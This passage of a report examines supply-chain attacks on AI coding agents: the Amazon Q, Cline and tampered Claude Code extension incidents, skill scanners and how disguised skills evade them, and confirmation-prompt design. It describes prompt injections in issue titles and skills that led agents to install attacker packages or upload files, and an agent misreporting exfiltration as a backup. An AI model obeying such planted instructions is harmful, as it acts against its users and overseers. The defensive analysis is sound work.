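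A count of servers also doesn't measure how many people each one reaches. Suppose 82 of 100 malicious servers were malicious from the start and had 20 users each, while the other 18 were established servers with 1,000 users each before an attacker changed them. Those 18 would account for about 92% of the affected users. Real user numbers could be quite different, but an established extension is more valuable to an attacker because it already has more users.

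The same research suggests that some changes would be hard to see. According to OX, 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, so outsiders could not verify which code was running. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious text in a tool's description), and none ran code during installation or loading. A later version of such a skill may differ from a harmless one by a single English sentence, which a user who checks only for new scripts would miss.

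## Updates of the agent program itself

An attacker who gets a malicious version into the agent's own updates can reach even developers who never install a skill, plugin or MCP server. The code can run without any decision by a model, and developers see no new extension that might make them suspicious.

### How a release reaches users

Suppose a developer uses a coding agent as an extension in her code editor. The agent's makers keep its source code in a repository. To release a new version, their build system fetches the dependencies, packs everything into one file and uploads it to a marketplace. It identifies the publisher by sending a token, a long string of characters that works like a password. The developer's editor checks the marketplace for newer versions, then downloads and loads them. Agents that run in a terminal often reach users through npm in much the same way.

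VS Code gets extensions from Microsoft's marketplace, which Microsoft's terms limit to its own products. Editors built on the same code, such as Cursor and Windsurf, therefore rely on Open VSX, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*. The Eclipse Foundation runs Open VSX, and its *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (2026) describes new checks for impersonation, leaked passwords and known malicious patterns before an extension is published. Cursor also has its own marketplace, which serves cached copies of extensions.

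Whoever holds the publishing token can upload a file with a higher version number, and update programs will treat it as the newest release. The attacker doesn't have to change the source code, so developers who watch the repository see nothing unusual. With one stolen token, an attacker can therefore reach every machine that updates before somebody removes the file. Khan notes in *Clinejection* that Cline's makers had announced 5 million installs, so the number of machines affected could have been very large.

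A token can also grant more access than its owner expects. Khan points out that Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX tie tokens to a publisher, not to a single extension. If a publisher offers a test version and a normal version, a token meant for the test version can also publish the normal one.

Some tokens leak through carelessness. In October 2025, the security company Wiz found that several extensions had exposed their publishing tokens in public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Eclipse Foundation Revokes Leaked Open VSX Tokens Following Wiz Discovery* (2025). The Eclipse Foundation revoked a small number of them and began making new tokens expire sooner, to limit how long a leaked one would work.

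### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to the public repository of the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding agent. According to a security bulletin that month from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the attacker used a GitHub token in AWS's build configuration that had too many permissions. AWS's release process then included the code in version 1.84.0 of the extension and published it to users.

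The code contained a prompt that told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS found that the code had changed nothing in customers' systems because a syntax error had stopped it from running. AWS replaced the release with version 1.85.0. The extension had more than 900,000 installs at the time, but that figure isn't a count of the people who received the malicious version.

### Cline's triage agent

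The attack on Cline began with an agent that its developers had set up. On 21 December 2025, they added Claude Code to their build system to sort new GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run terminal commands. Its prompt included the issue's title, so a stranger could write part of the prompt.

Security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this and wrote an issue title containing a report of a tool error and an instruction for the agent to install a helper package before it continued sorting the issue. The package's address began with the name of Cline's repository but could point to files in someone else's copy of the project. The package had an install script, and npm still ran such scripts by default, so the attacker's code would run before the model could inspect it.

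According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the triage job could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change the code. The only secret it could access directly was a key for Anthropic's models. A separate job held the publishing tokens and used them to build and release a test version every night.

The two jobs shared a cache, where GitHub keeps files such as dependencies so jobs don't have to download them every time. A job can't overwrite an existing entry. But once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the entries unused for longest, and since November 2025 it has done so immediately. An attacker inside the triage job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then save tampered dependencies under the same names. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job would load them and run the attacker's code with access to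 the tokens for npm, Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX.

Khan demonstrated the first part of this chain. In a copy of Cline's repository, Claude Opus 4.5 installed his package in every attempt, although he doesn't say how many there were. He inferred the later steps from Cline's configuration and from his earlier research, which used the same cache technique on other projects. He says an attacker could then steal the tokens and publish a malicious release.

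### From the first report to the stolen token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email. He wrote again a week later, sent Cline's chief executive a message on 18 January, and tried once more on 7 February. Cline still had not fixed the flaw, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes.

Somebody else had already tried the attack. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes searching an archive of public GitHub activity and finding an issue opened on 28 January (UTC) with a title much like Khan's. The account that opened it had a name imitating GitHub's automation service. Within minutes, somebody closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

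This was 12 days before Khan published his article, so the intruder can't have got the idea from it. The intruder may have got it from Khan's tests, which he had run in a public copy of the repository where anyone could read the titles. Bargury thinks the intruder found the tests there.

Other signs also pointed to a break-in. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that matched the traces left by a cache-attack tool Khan had released. On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan and claimed to have working tokens for npm and Open VSX. Khan forwarded this to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all its publishing tokens.

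Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff saw no active tokens on npm's management page for the organisation, but that page didn't list the exposed token. It still worked on 17 February, when someone used it to publish a version of Cline.

The person who opened the January issue probably also published that version, but this has not been proven. Bargury says with high confidence that it was the same person. He thinks the intruder was a bug hunter, partly because the same account had tested a repository of the software company New Relic a day earlier. But he shows no direct link between the account and the upload almost three weeks later. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen, and Rizwan attributes the upload only to "a third party". Khan's chain is the best available explanation for the theft, and the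 failed nightly jobs support it, but somebody else could have obtained the token in those weeks.

### Version 2.3.0

The unauthorised release, version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, appeared on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Its program file was identical to the one in version 2.2.3. The intruder had changed only the package's settings file, adding a new version number and an install script that fetched and installed the latest version of OpenClaw, another agent. Anyone who installed or updated Cline from npm could therefore get OpenClaw without asking for it.

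StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for software releases, flagged Cline 2.3.0 fourteen minutes after it appeared, partly because it lacked the signed record of origin that earlier releases carried. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. Seven minutes later, about eight hours after 2.3.0 appeared, Cline marked that version as deprecated. Deprecation warns users but doesn't delete the file, which was still on npm the next day, according to *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026).

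StepSecurity's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, which is close to the package's normal traffic for eight hours. The number of affected people was probably lower, because the count includes build systems and repeat installations. It's unclear how many of the downloads updated an existing copy, and how many of those updates were automatic.

Users of Cline's editor extensions were not affected. Cline had correctly revoked the tokens for Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX on 9 February, and its extension for JetBrains editors used separate credentials that the flaw did not expose. If Cline had made its mistake with the Microsoft or Open VSX token, the intruder could have sent an update to users of the VS Code extension, many of whom would have received it automatically.

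### Disagreement about the damage

Plate, who writes for the security company Endor Labs, considers the overall impact low and compares the attack to a prank. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the install script didn't start the background service through which it accepts commands. He sees no need for users to replace their passwords and keys.

Likhith considers the release more serious than Plate does, but Plate's account fits what was actually released better. Likhith notes that OpenClaw can run commands and read the whole disk, and that its background service keeps running after a restart. Likhith also cites a serious flaw that let attackers take control of that service. However, OpenClaw can do these things only once somebody sets it up, and the script only installed it. The flaw affected versions before 2026.1.29, while the script fetched the latest version in mid-February.

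Plate assessed only the harm that occurred. SafeDep points out that the same script could have installed a password stealer on every affected machine, and Bargury therefore objects to the low severity rating in Cline's advisory. Cline says it delivered no malicious code to anyone, while OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, classifies the release as malicious code. Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenClaw is harmless in itself but the intruder installed it without permission.

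### Cline's repairs

Cline removed its AI triage jobs and said that any future ones would have read access but could not run commands. It also stopped using the shared cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. Either change would have blocked Khan's attack chain.

The company also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a short-lived credential that its build system gets from GitHub for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. Plate notes that Cline had already set up this method before the attack but had left the old one enabled, which let the intruder bypass the new one. An attacker who takes over the build job could still publish under the new arrangement, which makes removing the shared cache more important.

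When Cline replaces a credential, its staff must now test that the old one has stopped working. Cline also checked every release from 21 December to 17 February against its source code or build records and found no other unauthorised version. Cline did this audit itself, but anyone can repeat part of it because the source code and the npm packages are public.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

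On 29 October 2026, Cursor users who installed or updated Anthropic's Claude Code extension could receive a version with a backdoor, numbered 2.1.312 or 2.1.313. The malicious versions were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026).

The attacker had inserted 66 lines of code before the genuine program and left the rest unchanged, so the extension still worked. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) explains that the added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. The user didn't have to open Claude Code or type anything. The attack used no install script, so a package manager that blocks install scripts would not have stopped it.

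The code tried to give the attacker lasting access through SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for logging in as the user. It then opened a connection from the user's machine to the attacker's server, which the attacker could use to connect back. If the connection dropped, the code tried again after about a minute. It also created startup entries on Mac, Windows and Linux that would restore the connection after a restart, even if the user had removed the extension.

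Finally, it sent the attacker a description of the machine, including the username, operating system, network address and the user's Git email address. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked as if they held passwords or keys. The names alone would help an attacker choose which machines to search first.

On most machines, the attacker probably couldn't log in. The planted key works only if the computer accepts SSH logins, and switching that on requires administrator rights. Hall also found a mistake in the Mac code. It checked whether remote login was off, got an error because it lacked the rights to check, and then proceeded as if remote login were already on. The Windows code called a program that Windows doesn't normally have. These mistakes didn't protect users whose machines already accepted SSH logins.

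Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline, which cut the connections. Nobody has published how many machines, if any, the attacker logged in to.

### How the attacker reached Cursor's marketplace

By mid-November, Cursor had traced the attack to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that Fireworks exposed a key Cursor had given it to a storage area for sharing data. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Some of these records contained passwords or keys, which gave the attacker access to online services that Cursor used for its work. The attacker found more data there, including credentials that customers had sent to Cursor's support staff.

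One of the stolen credentials opened the marketplace's cache. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, according to Cursor, the attacker placed the malicious copies "directly on the cache". The attacker therefore didn't need Anthropic's publishing token or have to upload anything to a registry. Checks that a registry makes before publication, such as those at Open VSX, could not have caught the malicious copies because the copies never went through them.

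The first reports disagreed about where the malicious version had appeared. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) said that its copy came from Open VSX, but also that OpenSourceMalware had not established the origin of the files. Help Net Security also named Open VSX. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed that Open VSX was affected, and Hall, whose company Phorion discovered the backdoor, said it had appeared on Cursor's marketplace. Cursor's later findings support Sharma and Hall, and the evidence for a malicious copy on Open VSX is now weak.

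Other channels appear to have been unaffected. Microsoft found no malicious package on its own marketplace or on npm, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Anthropic said that neither its systems nor its employees' laptops had been compromised, according to Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* (2026). Cursor found no tampering with other extensions, its editor or the editor's official updates. These statements come from the companies involved, but they are consistent with each other and with the cause Cursor found.

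Cursor shut down the marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service within about a day. It also cancelled the Fireworks key and moved its model traffic to other providers. Cursor last detected malicious activity on 1 November, so the attacker may have kept some access to its systems for a few days after the extension was gone.

### The three attacks compared

| | Amazon Q, July 2025 | Cline, February 2026 | Claude Code extension, October 2026 |
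|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | GitHub token in the build configuration, used to change the source code | npm publishing token | Internal Cursor credential, used to place files in the marketplace's cache |
| Time live | Days | About 8 hours | About 11 hours |
| Reach | Unknown | About 4,000 downloads | At most 5,000 users |
| Harm | None, according to AWS | A second agent that users had not asked for | Login keys and startup entries on users' machines, and details of the machines sent to the attacker |

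Cline's figure for reach is a count of downloads and Cursor's is an upper limit on the number of users, so comparing them doesn't show which attack reached more people.

The Claude Code extension did the most harm of the three, but even it did less than it could have. Amazon Q's attacker made a syntax error, Cline's chose a harmless program, and Cursor's wrote code that failed on many computers. Quick removal also limited how many people received the last two. Defences on users' machines had little effect. An attacker with the same access and better code could have stolen passwords within seconds of an update, so removal after eight hours would have been too late for anyone who had already installed it.

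Better resistance to prompt injection would have helped in only some of these cases. It could have stopped the first step of the Cline attack, where a model followed a stranger's instructions, and it might have protected Amazon Q users if the malicious prompt had worked. It would not have protected a Cline user whose package manager ran the install script, or a Cursor user whose editor loaded the tampered extension.

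The entry point also determines what an investigator has to check to find the malicious code. At Amazon, the code was in the public repository, so the published extension matched its source, and only a review of the source could have caught it. Cline's source was clean, but the npm package contained a script that the source did not. In Cursor's case, both Anthropic's source and its official releases were clean, so to find the backdoor by comparison, an investigator would have had to compare the file Cursor delivered with the one Anthropic published.

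## Scanning extensions before installation

A marketplace can scan an extension before listing it, and a user can scan it before installing it. A scanner may compare the files with known patterns, have a language model judge them, or run the extension in isolation and record its behaviour. Many products combine these methods.

### Matching known patterns

The narrowest check compares a file's hash with the hashes of known malware. It causes almost no false alarms, but it detects only exact copies, because changing a single character changes the hash. Broader rules flag suspicious combinations of actions, such as a script that reads saved passwords and sends data to an outside address.

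*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such rules detect malicious skills. The researchers built a scanner that looks for dangerous commands, unusual data, and code that sends private files over the network. They ran it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they made by inserting attacks into real skills. The scanner caught 62% of the malicious skills, including 26 of the 28 that stole data. But it caught only five of the 12 prompt injections and none of the 11 skills that deleted the user's files or corrupted their permissions.

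These groups are small, but the failures have a clear cause. A command that deletes a project folder looks the same in an attack as in a legitimate cleanup script, and a prompt injection may contain no code at all. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports that OpenClaw gave a similar warning about its own marketplace, saying that an instruction in ordinary English to do something malicious "won't trigger a virus signature".

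Pattern matching also flags legitimate skills. Chen and colleagues scanned the instruction files of 138,133 real skills, at 142 a second, and flagged 1.75% of them. They read the highest-scoring ones and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners, which need dangerous-looking code to work.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can compare a skill's instructions with its advertised purpose. It may flag, for example, a presentation skill that uploads every finished file, because the skill has no need to do so, even if no single command in it is unusual. But like an agent using the skill, the model can't determine from the files who owns the server receiving the uploads. The attacker can also add text aimed at the model doing the scan, which is as vulnerable to prompt injection as any other.

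In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared scanners of both kinds on 3,944 malicious skills. They collected 703 of these from ClawHub, took 27 from scanners' own test files, and had a language model write the other 3,214. To test the model-written skills, they ran each one with a coding agent in an isolated container. They kept only skills that produced the intended behaviour or, for prompt injections, that the agent recognised as attacks and refused. The harmless comparison set was 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills.

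The researchers tested nine scanners in 12 configurations. The table shows six of them.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
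| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The three scanners at the top caught far more attacks, but they also flagged many more harmless skills. Harmless skills also install helper programs, run commands and request access keys, so a model has to decide whether the task justifies each action. VirusTotal's false-positive rate of 0.1% is probably an underestimate, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

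The ranking changed when Guo and colleagues counted only the 703 real skills. VirusTotal's score rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, and most of them delivered malware through a false prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only three of the 33 that stole passwords or keys directly. Its high score on real skills therefore mostly reflects a few large campaigns.

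The full benchmark has the opposite weakness, because the researchers designed it to cover 108 combinations of attack and hiding place about equally, and no marketplace contains that mix. A scanner's score on real skills is a better guide to what it would have caught so far, while the full set better shows how well it would work if attackers changed methods.

### Disguised skills

An attacker can also change a skill until a particular scanner accepts it. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, July 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, measured how often this works. The researchers took 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub, all matching published lists of known threats. Their program, SkillCloak, disguised the skills in two ways that changed their appearance but kept their harmful behaviour.

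The researchers tested eight scanners and counted a skill only if a scanner had flagged it before it was disguised. The stronger disguise got past every scanner more than 90% of the time. The milder one got past most of the rule-based scanners more than 80% of the time, and past Cisco's combination of rules and a language model 96% of the time. The researchers ran Cisco's scanner and one other that uses a language model on a random sample of only 100 skills, so the results for those two are less precise.

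In a separate test with 87 tasks, Codex and Claude Code succeeded about as often with disguised skills as with the originals, so the disguised skills' performance would give a user no reason to suspect them.

The study assumes that the attacker can read a scanner's rules and try again after each failure. This is realistic for the scanners it tested, because their code is public. A marketplace that kept its rules secret would be harder to fool, although an attacker could still submit several versions and see which ones it accepted.

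### Running the extension in isolation

A skill that steals passwords must read them and send them somewhere, however its files look. Ji and colleagues built a second program, SkillDetonate, to catch such actions. It gives the skill to an agent in an isolated container and records which files, programs and network addresses the agent uses. When the agent opens a sensitive file, SkillDetonate supplies a marker in place of the real contents and tracks where the marker goes. It raises an alarm if the marker is sent to an unapproved address, or if the skill changes files outside permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

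SkillDetonate caught 97% of the malicious skills in a synthetic benchmark, counting both original and disguised versions. It caught 87% of 622 real malicious skills from MalSkillBench, and disguising them again made little difference. Cisco's scanner, using only rules, caught 98.6% of the same skills undisguised but only about 10% once they were disguised.

The 87% figure leaves out 81 of MalSkillBench's 703 real skills because their effects could not be reproduced in a single Linux container. A marketplace would have to check those skills too. If SkillDetonate had missed all of them, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

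SkillDetonate raised false alarms on three of 150 harmless samples, a rate of 2%, which is low for a tool that catches so much. But some of those samples were disguised versions of the same skills, and with so few samples, the true rate could be below 1% or above 5%.

Most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed contained a malicious instruction that the test agent read but did not carry out, so there was no harmful action to record. A user's agent may run a different model that follows the instruction. Other missed skills needed a server that had gone offline, or an account or access key that the researchers had not set up. An attacker can also write a skill that checks for signs of a test and does nothing harmful if it finds them.

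Running skills to check them is also slow. SkillDetonate took 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, collected 66,157 skills from ClawHub. Checking all of them once with SkillDetonate would take one machine about 117 days. A marketplace could spread the work over many machines, but checking every skill daily would keep about 117 of them running constantly.

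### How many alarms are false

Zhao and colleagues confirmed that 627 of those ClawHub skills (0.95%) were malicious. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because they could only confirm skills that their scanner had flagged. Suppose a marketplace lists 10,000 skills, of which 100 (1%) are malicious.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious. With the error rates from MalSkillBench, Sentry's full mode would catch 98 of them, but it would also flag 2,319 (23.4%) of the 9,900 harmless skills. Only about 4% of its 2,417 alarms would be real.

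In general, if *s* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

Because there are 99 harmless skills for every malicious one, even a small false-alarm rate *f* produces many false alarms. The table applies the formula to several scanners. For SkillDetonate, it uses the 87% detection rate on real skills and the 2% false-alarm rate.

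| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills passed | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98 | 2 | 2,319 | 4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | 13 | 1,535 | 5% |
| SkillDetonate | 87 | 13 | 198 | 31% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29 | 71 | 203 | 12% |
| VirusTotal | 22 | 78 | 10 | 69% |

These results depend heavily on how many skills are malicious. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, as in Liu and colleagues' confirmed count, fewer than 1% of the alarms from Sentry's full mode would be real.

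A scanner's precision (the share of its alarms that are real) depends on how common malicious skills are, so a published figure can mislead. Zhao and colleagues tested their scanner on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. It caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, and 80.2% of its alarms were real. With the same error rates in a marketplace where 1% of skills are malicious, only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

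Running scanners in sequence can reduce alarms to a manageable number. If the marketplace ran SkillDetonate only on the 2,417 skills that Sentry had flagged, one machine could finish in about four days. About 86 malicious and 46 harmless skills would be flagged, few enough for a person to review, while 14 malicious skills would be missed. This estimate assumes that the two scanners make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a harmless skill that installs programs and changes system files could set off both.

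### What ClawHub added

After the first reports of malicious skills in February 2026, ClawHub began checking every published skill with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the process. ClawHub looks up the skill's hash in VirusTotal's database and, if it finds no match, uploads the skill for analysis by a language-model tool called Code Insight. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw's maintainers called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and said that a well-hidden prompt injection could still get through.

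ClawHub also added a scanner called ClawScan, and on 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would help with screening. Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May, before NVIDIA joined, and found five malicious skills that users could still download.

Two of these were the fake TradingView assistants published in May. ClawHub's audit gave one a "Pass" and showed no verdict for the other. This is more worrying than failing to catch a clever new disguise, because the skills reused ClawHavoc's false prerequisite, which researchers had described publicly more than three months earlier.

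A third skill carried its malicious command in an oversized file, which many scanners skip. The security company JFrog had reported this skill in March, but in mid-May it was still available with a clean result from VirusTotal.

The last two skills abused the agent for money without installing malware. One posed as a financial adviser and recommended products through links that paid its publisher. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency so its operator could profit from the launch of a new token. A scanner that looks for stolen passwords or malicious programs would find little in either, and some reviewers might class the first as undisclosed advertising.

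OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many ClawHub had blocked, so its findings show that the scans can fail but not how often. The 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues found also suggest that the scans can fail. They must have collected the skills after the scanning began, since ClawHub had only about 10,700 skills in mid-February. But ClawHub may already have put warnings on some of the 627.

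### Changes after a clean scan

A scan doesn't cover pages that a skill fetches later, as AIR's landing-page skill showed. The financial adviser skill that Unit 42 found downloaded its list of about 60 products from the publisher's website every time someone used it, so the publisher could change the recommendations after the skill had passed the scan.

Neither fetching the linked page during the scan nor running the skill in isolation solves this. Either test would have found nothing harmful in AIR's skill while its links still led to the real documentation. SkillDetonate's 87% doesn't cover such cases, because Ji and colleagues count a skill as malicious only if the harm comes from its own files.

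A new version needs a new scan because its files are different. ClawHub's daily rescans can catch malicious updates as well as old skills whose malware VirusTotal has only just started to detect.

Ji and colleagues suggest recording a hash of the skill's files during the scan and checking it before every use. The harness could then block a changed skill until someone had scanned it again, but this would also block legitimate skills that update themselves.

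## Asking for confirmation before installing or updating

When a skill's files have changed since the last scan, the harness can ask the user whether to accept the new version. This protects the user only if the harness asks before the new code runs and she can tell from the question what she is accepting.

### What a confirmation has to do

The harness has to enforce the confirmation. If a user only tells the agent to ask before it installs anything, the model decides whether to ask, and text in a README or a skill can persuade it not to. The harness can also drop the instruction when it condenses a long conversation. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier respects limits that the user states in conversation, but Anthropic's documentation of permission modes warns that a limit no longer applies once the message that contained it is gone. For a hard guarantee, the documentation recommends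 a deny rule, which the harness applies in every mode.

The question must also identify exactly what the user is accepting, including where the files come from, which version they are, and how they differ from the ones she has. The MCPoison flaw arose because Cursor tied approval only to a server's name. The harness must then check that the files it installs are exactly the ones it described. Plugin4Shell was possible because this check was missing. The approval should cover only that installation or update.

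Finally, the question must come before any new code runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which it came too late. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. In the most direct case, a repository's settings file contained a hook, which Claude Code ran before it asked the question. A developer who had cloned the repository only to review somebody's changes could therefore run an attacker's code without agreeing to anything. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings.

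### A useful prompt and a useless one

Suppose a developer uses a plugin that turns meeting notes into task lists. An attacker steals the plugin author's account and publishes version 4.1.0, which sends the notes to an outside server at the end of every session. The developer's harness could ask about the update in either of these ways.

| | Useless prompt | Useful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin | Meeting Notes | Meeting Notes, from the author's repository, version 4.0.3 to 4.1.0, with the hash of each |
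| Changes | "Bug fixes and improvements" | One new hook, which runs a script at the end of every session and contains a new web address |
| Published | Not shown | 50 minutes ago |
| Choices | Update, or remind me later | Install 4.1.0, keep 4.0.3, or read the changed files |
| Approval covers | This update and all later ones | Version 4.1.0 only |

The useless prompt repeats the attacker's release notes and gives her no reason to refuse. The useful one lets her ask why a note-taking plugin needs to contact a new address after every session, though it doesn't identify the update as malicious either. The harness can find the new hook by comparing the two sets of files, without relying on the author's description of them. The address is harder to find because an attacker can disguise it in the script. Comparing files would not have helped against AIR's landing-page skill, because its files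 stayed the same.

Claude Code gives more information about a new plugin than about an update. Its installation panel can list hooks and servers. According to Anthropic's plugin guide, the notice after an automatic update gives only the plugin's name and the command that loads the new version. The user could still disable the plugin before the next session loads that version, but the notice doesn't prompt her to decide.

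Claude Code is stricter with plugins that install by running a command the marketplace supplies. It shows the user the command and asks her to accept it. When she updates all the plugins from one marketplace together, Claude Code skips these, and she has to update each one separately.

### One approval, many actions

A user who approves a skill once may be approving everything it does later. Li and colleagues cite a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers used a malicious skill to run live ransomware. After one approval, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. By contrast, users of the older ChatGPT Plugins enabled a plugin separately for each conversation.

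A harness can limit this by prompting the user again before each command, as Claude Code does in manual mode. But these prompts also let the user give lasting approval. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt appears before the agent runs a project's tests with the command `npm test`. The user can approve it once, refuse, switch to auto mode, or choose "don't ask again" for all commands that begin with `npm test`. According to Anthropic, this choice is permanent within the project's folder for terminal commands, but lasts only until the session ends for file edits.

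*Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this option. The researchers took Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files and added an instruction to back up each finished presentation with a bundled Python script, which uploaded the file to an outside server. Then they asked Claude Code to change a slide. This normally takes several Python commands, and each time Claude Code asked for permission to run one, the researchers chose not to be asked again. When Claude Code reached the backup script, it treated the script as another Python command and ran it without asking.

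The attack depends on the user choosing the lasting approval and not reading the skill's files. The researchers say Claude Code "usually" let the script run, but don't report how many times they tried. In Claude's web version, the upload failed because the network rules allowed outgoing traffic only to package managers. The researchers then had the skill add a link to Claude's answer. The link contained a password from the presentation, and clicking it would leak the password.

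Anthropic has since limited such approvals in auto mode. When a session enters that mode, Claude Code suspends rules that allow any Python command or any terminal command, so the classifier can review those commands. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Who writes the explanation

In the PowerPoint test, the agent reported in its final summary that it had made a backup. The model may simply have repeated text from the skill. The attacker had also named the script file_backup.py, and Schmotz and colleagues point out that a call to a file with that name looks less suspicious than a request to send data to a strange website.

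The confirmation prompt has the same problem. In the npm test example, Claude Code displays the description "Run the test suite" above the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, says that the classifier never receives these descriptions or the agent's other messages, so that the agent can't "talk the classifier into making a bad call". A person reviewing the command does see the description, and may read only that if the command is long or unfamiliar.

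A harness could reduce this risk by showing facts it has determined itself, such as which files a command will replace, more prominently than the agent's description. For a bundled script, the confirmation prompt would also have to show the script's contents, because the relevant facts are there.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. The post introduced a sandbox as a remedy and reported that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, but didn't measure how people answered the prompts.

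The March 2026 post reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. The 93% comes from Claude Code's usage data, and the 97% presumably does too, but Anthropic doesn't state the period or the number of users for either, so the difference doesn't show that people became less careful.

A high approval rate is also weak evidence that users are careless. If 97% of an agent's commands are safe and useful, a user who examines every one should approve 97% of them. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts a task, compared with 3% of permission requests. People do refuse things when they read them, although they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they think it is unsafe.

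The August post describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

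The drop over a session is consistent with approval fatigue. The overall rate may underestimate how careful ordinary users are, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval as the default. But even if ordinary users were three times as careful as the testers, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

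Many users have set their agents to ask for confirmation less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that allows certain commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python or JavaScript, which is nearly as broad a permission. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point chosen "don't ask again" for terminal commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

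Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that gradually strays from its task, but it protects much less against an install script, which can steal a password file before the user can interrupt.

### Letting a classifier decide

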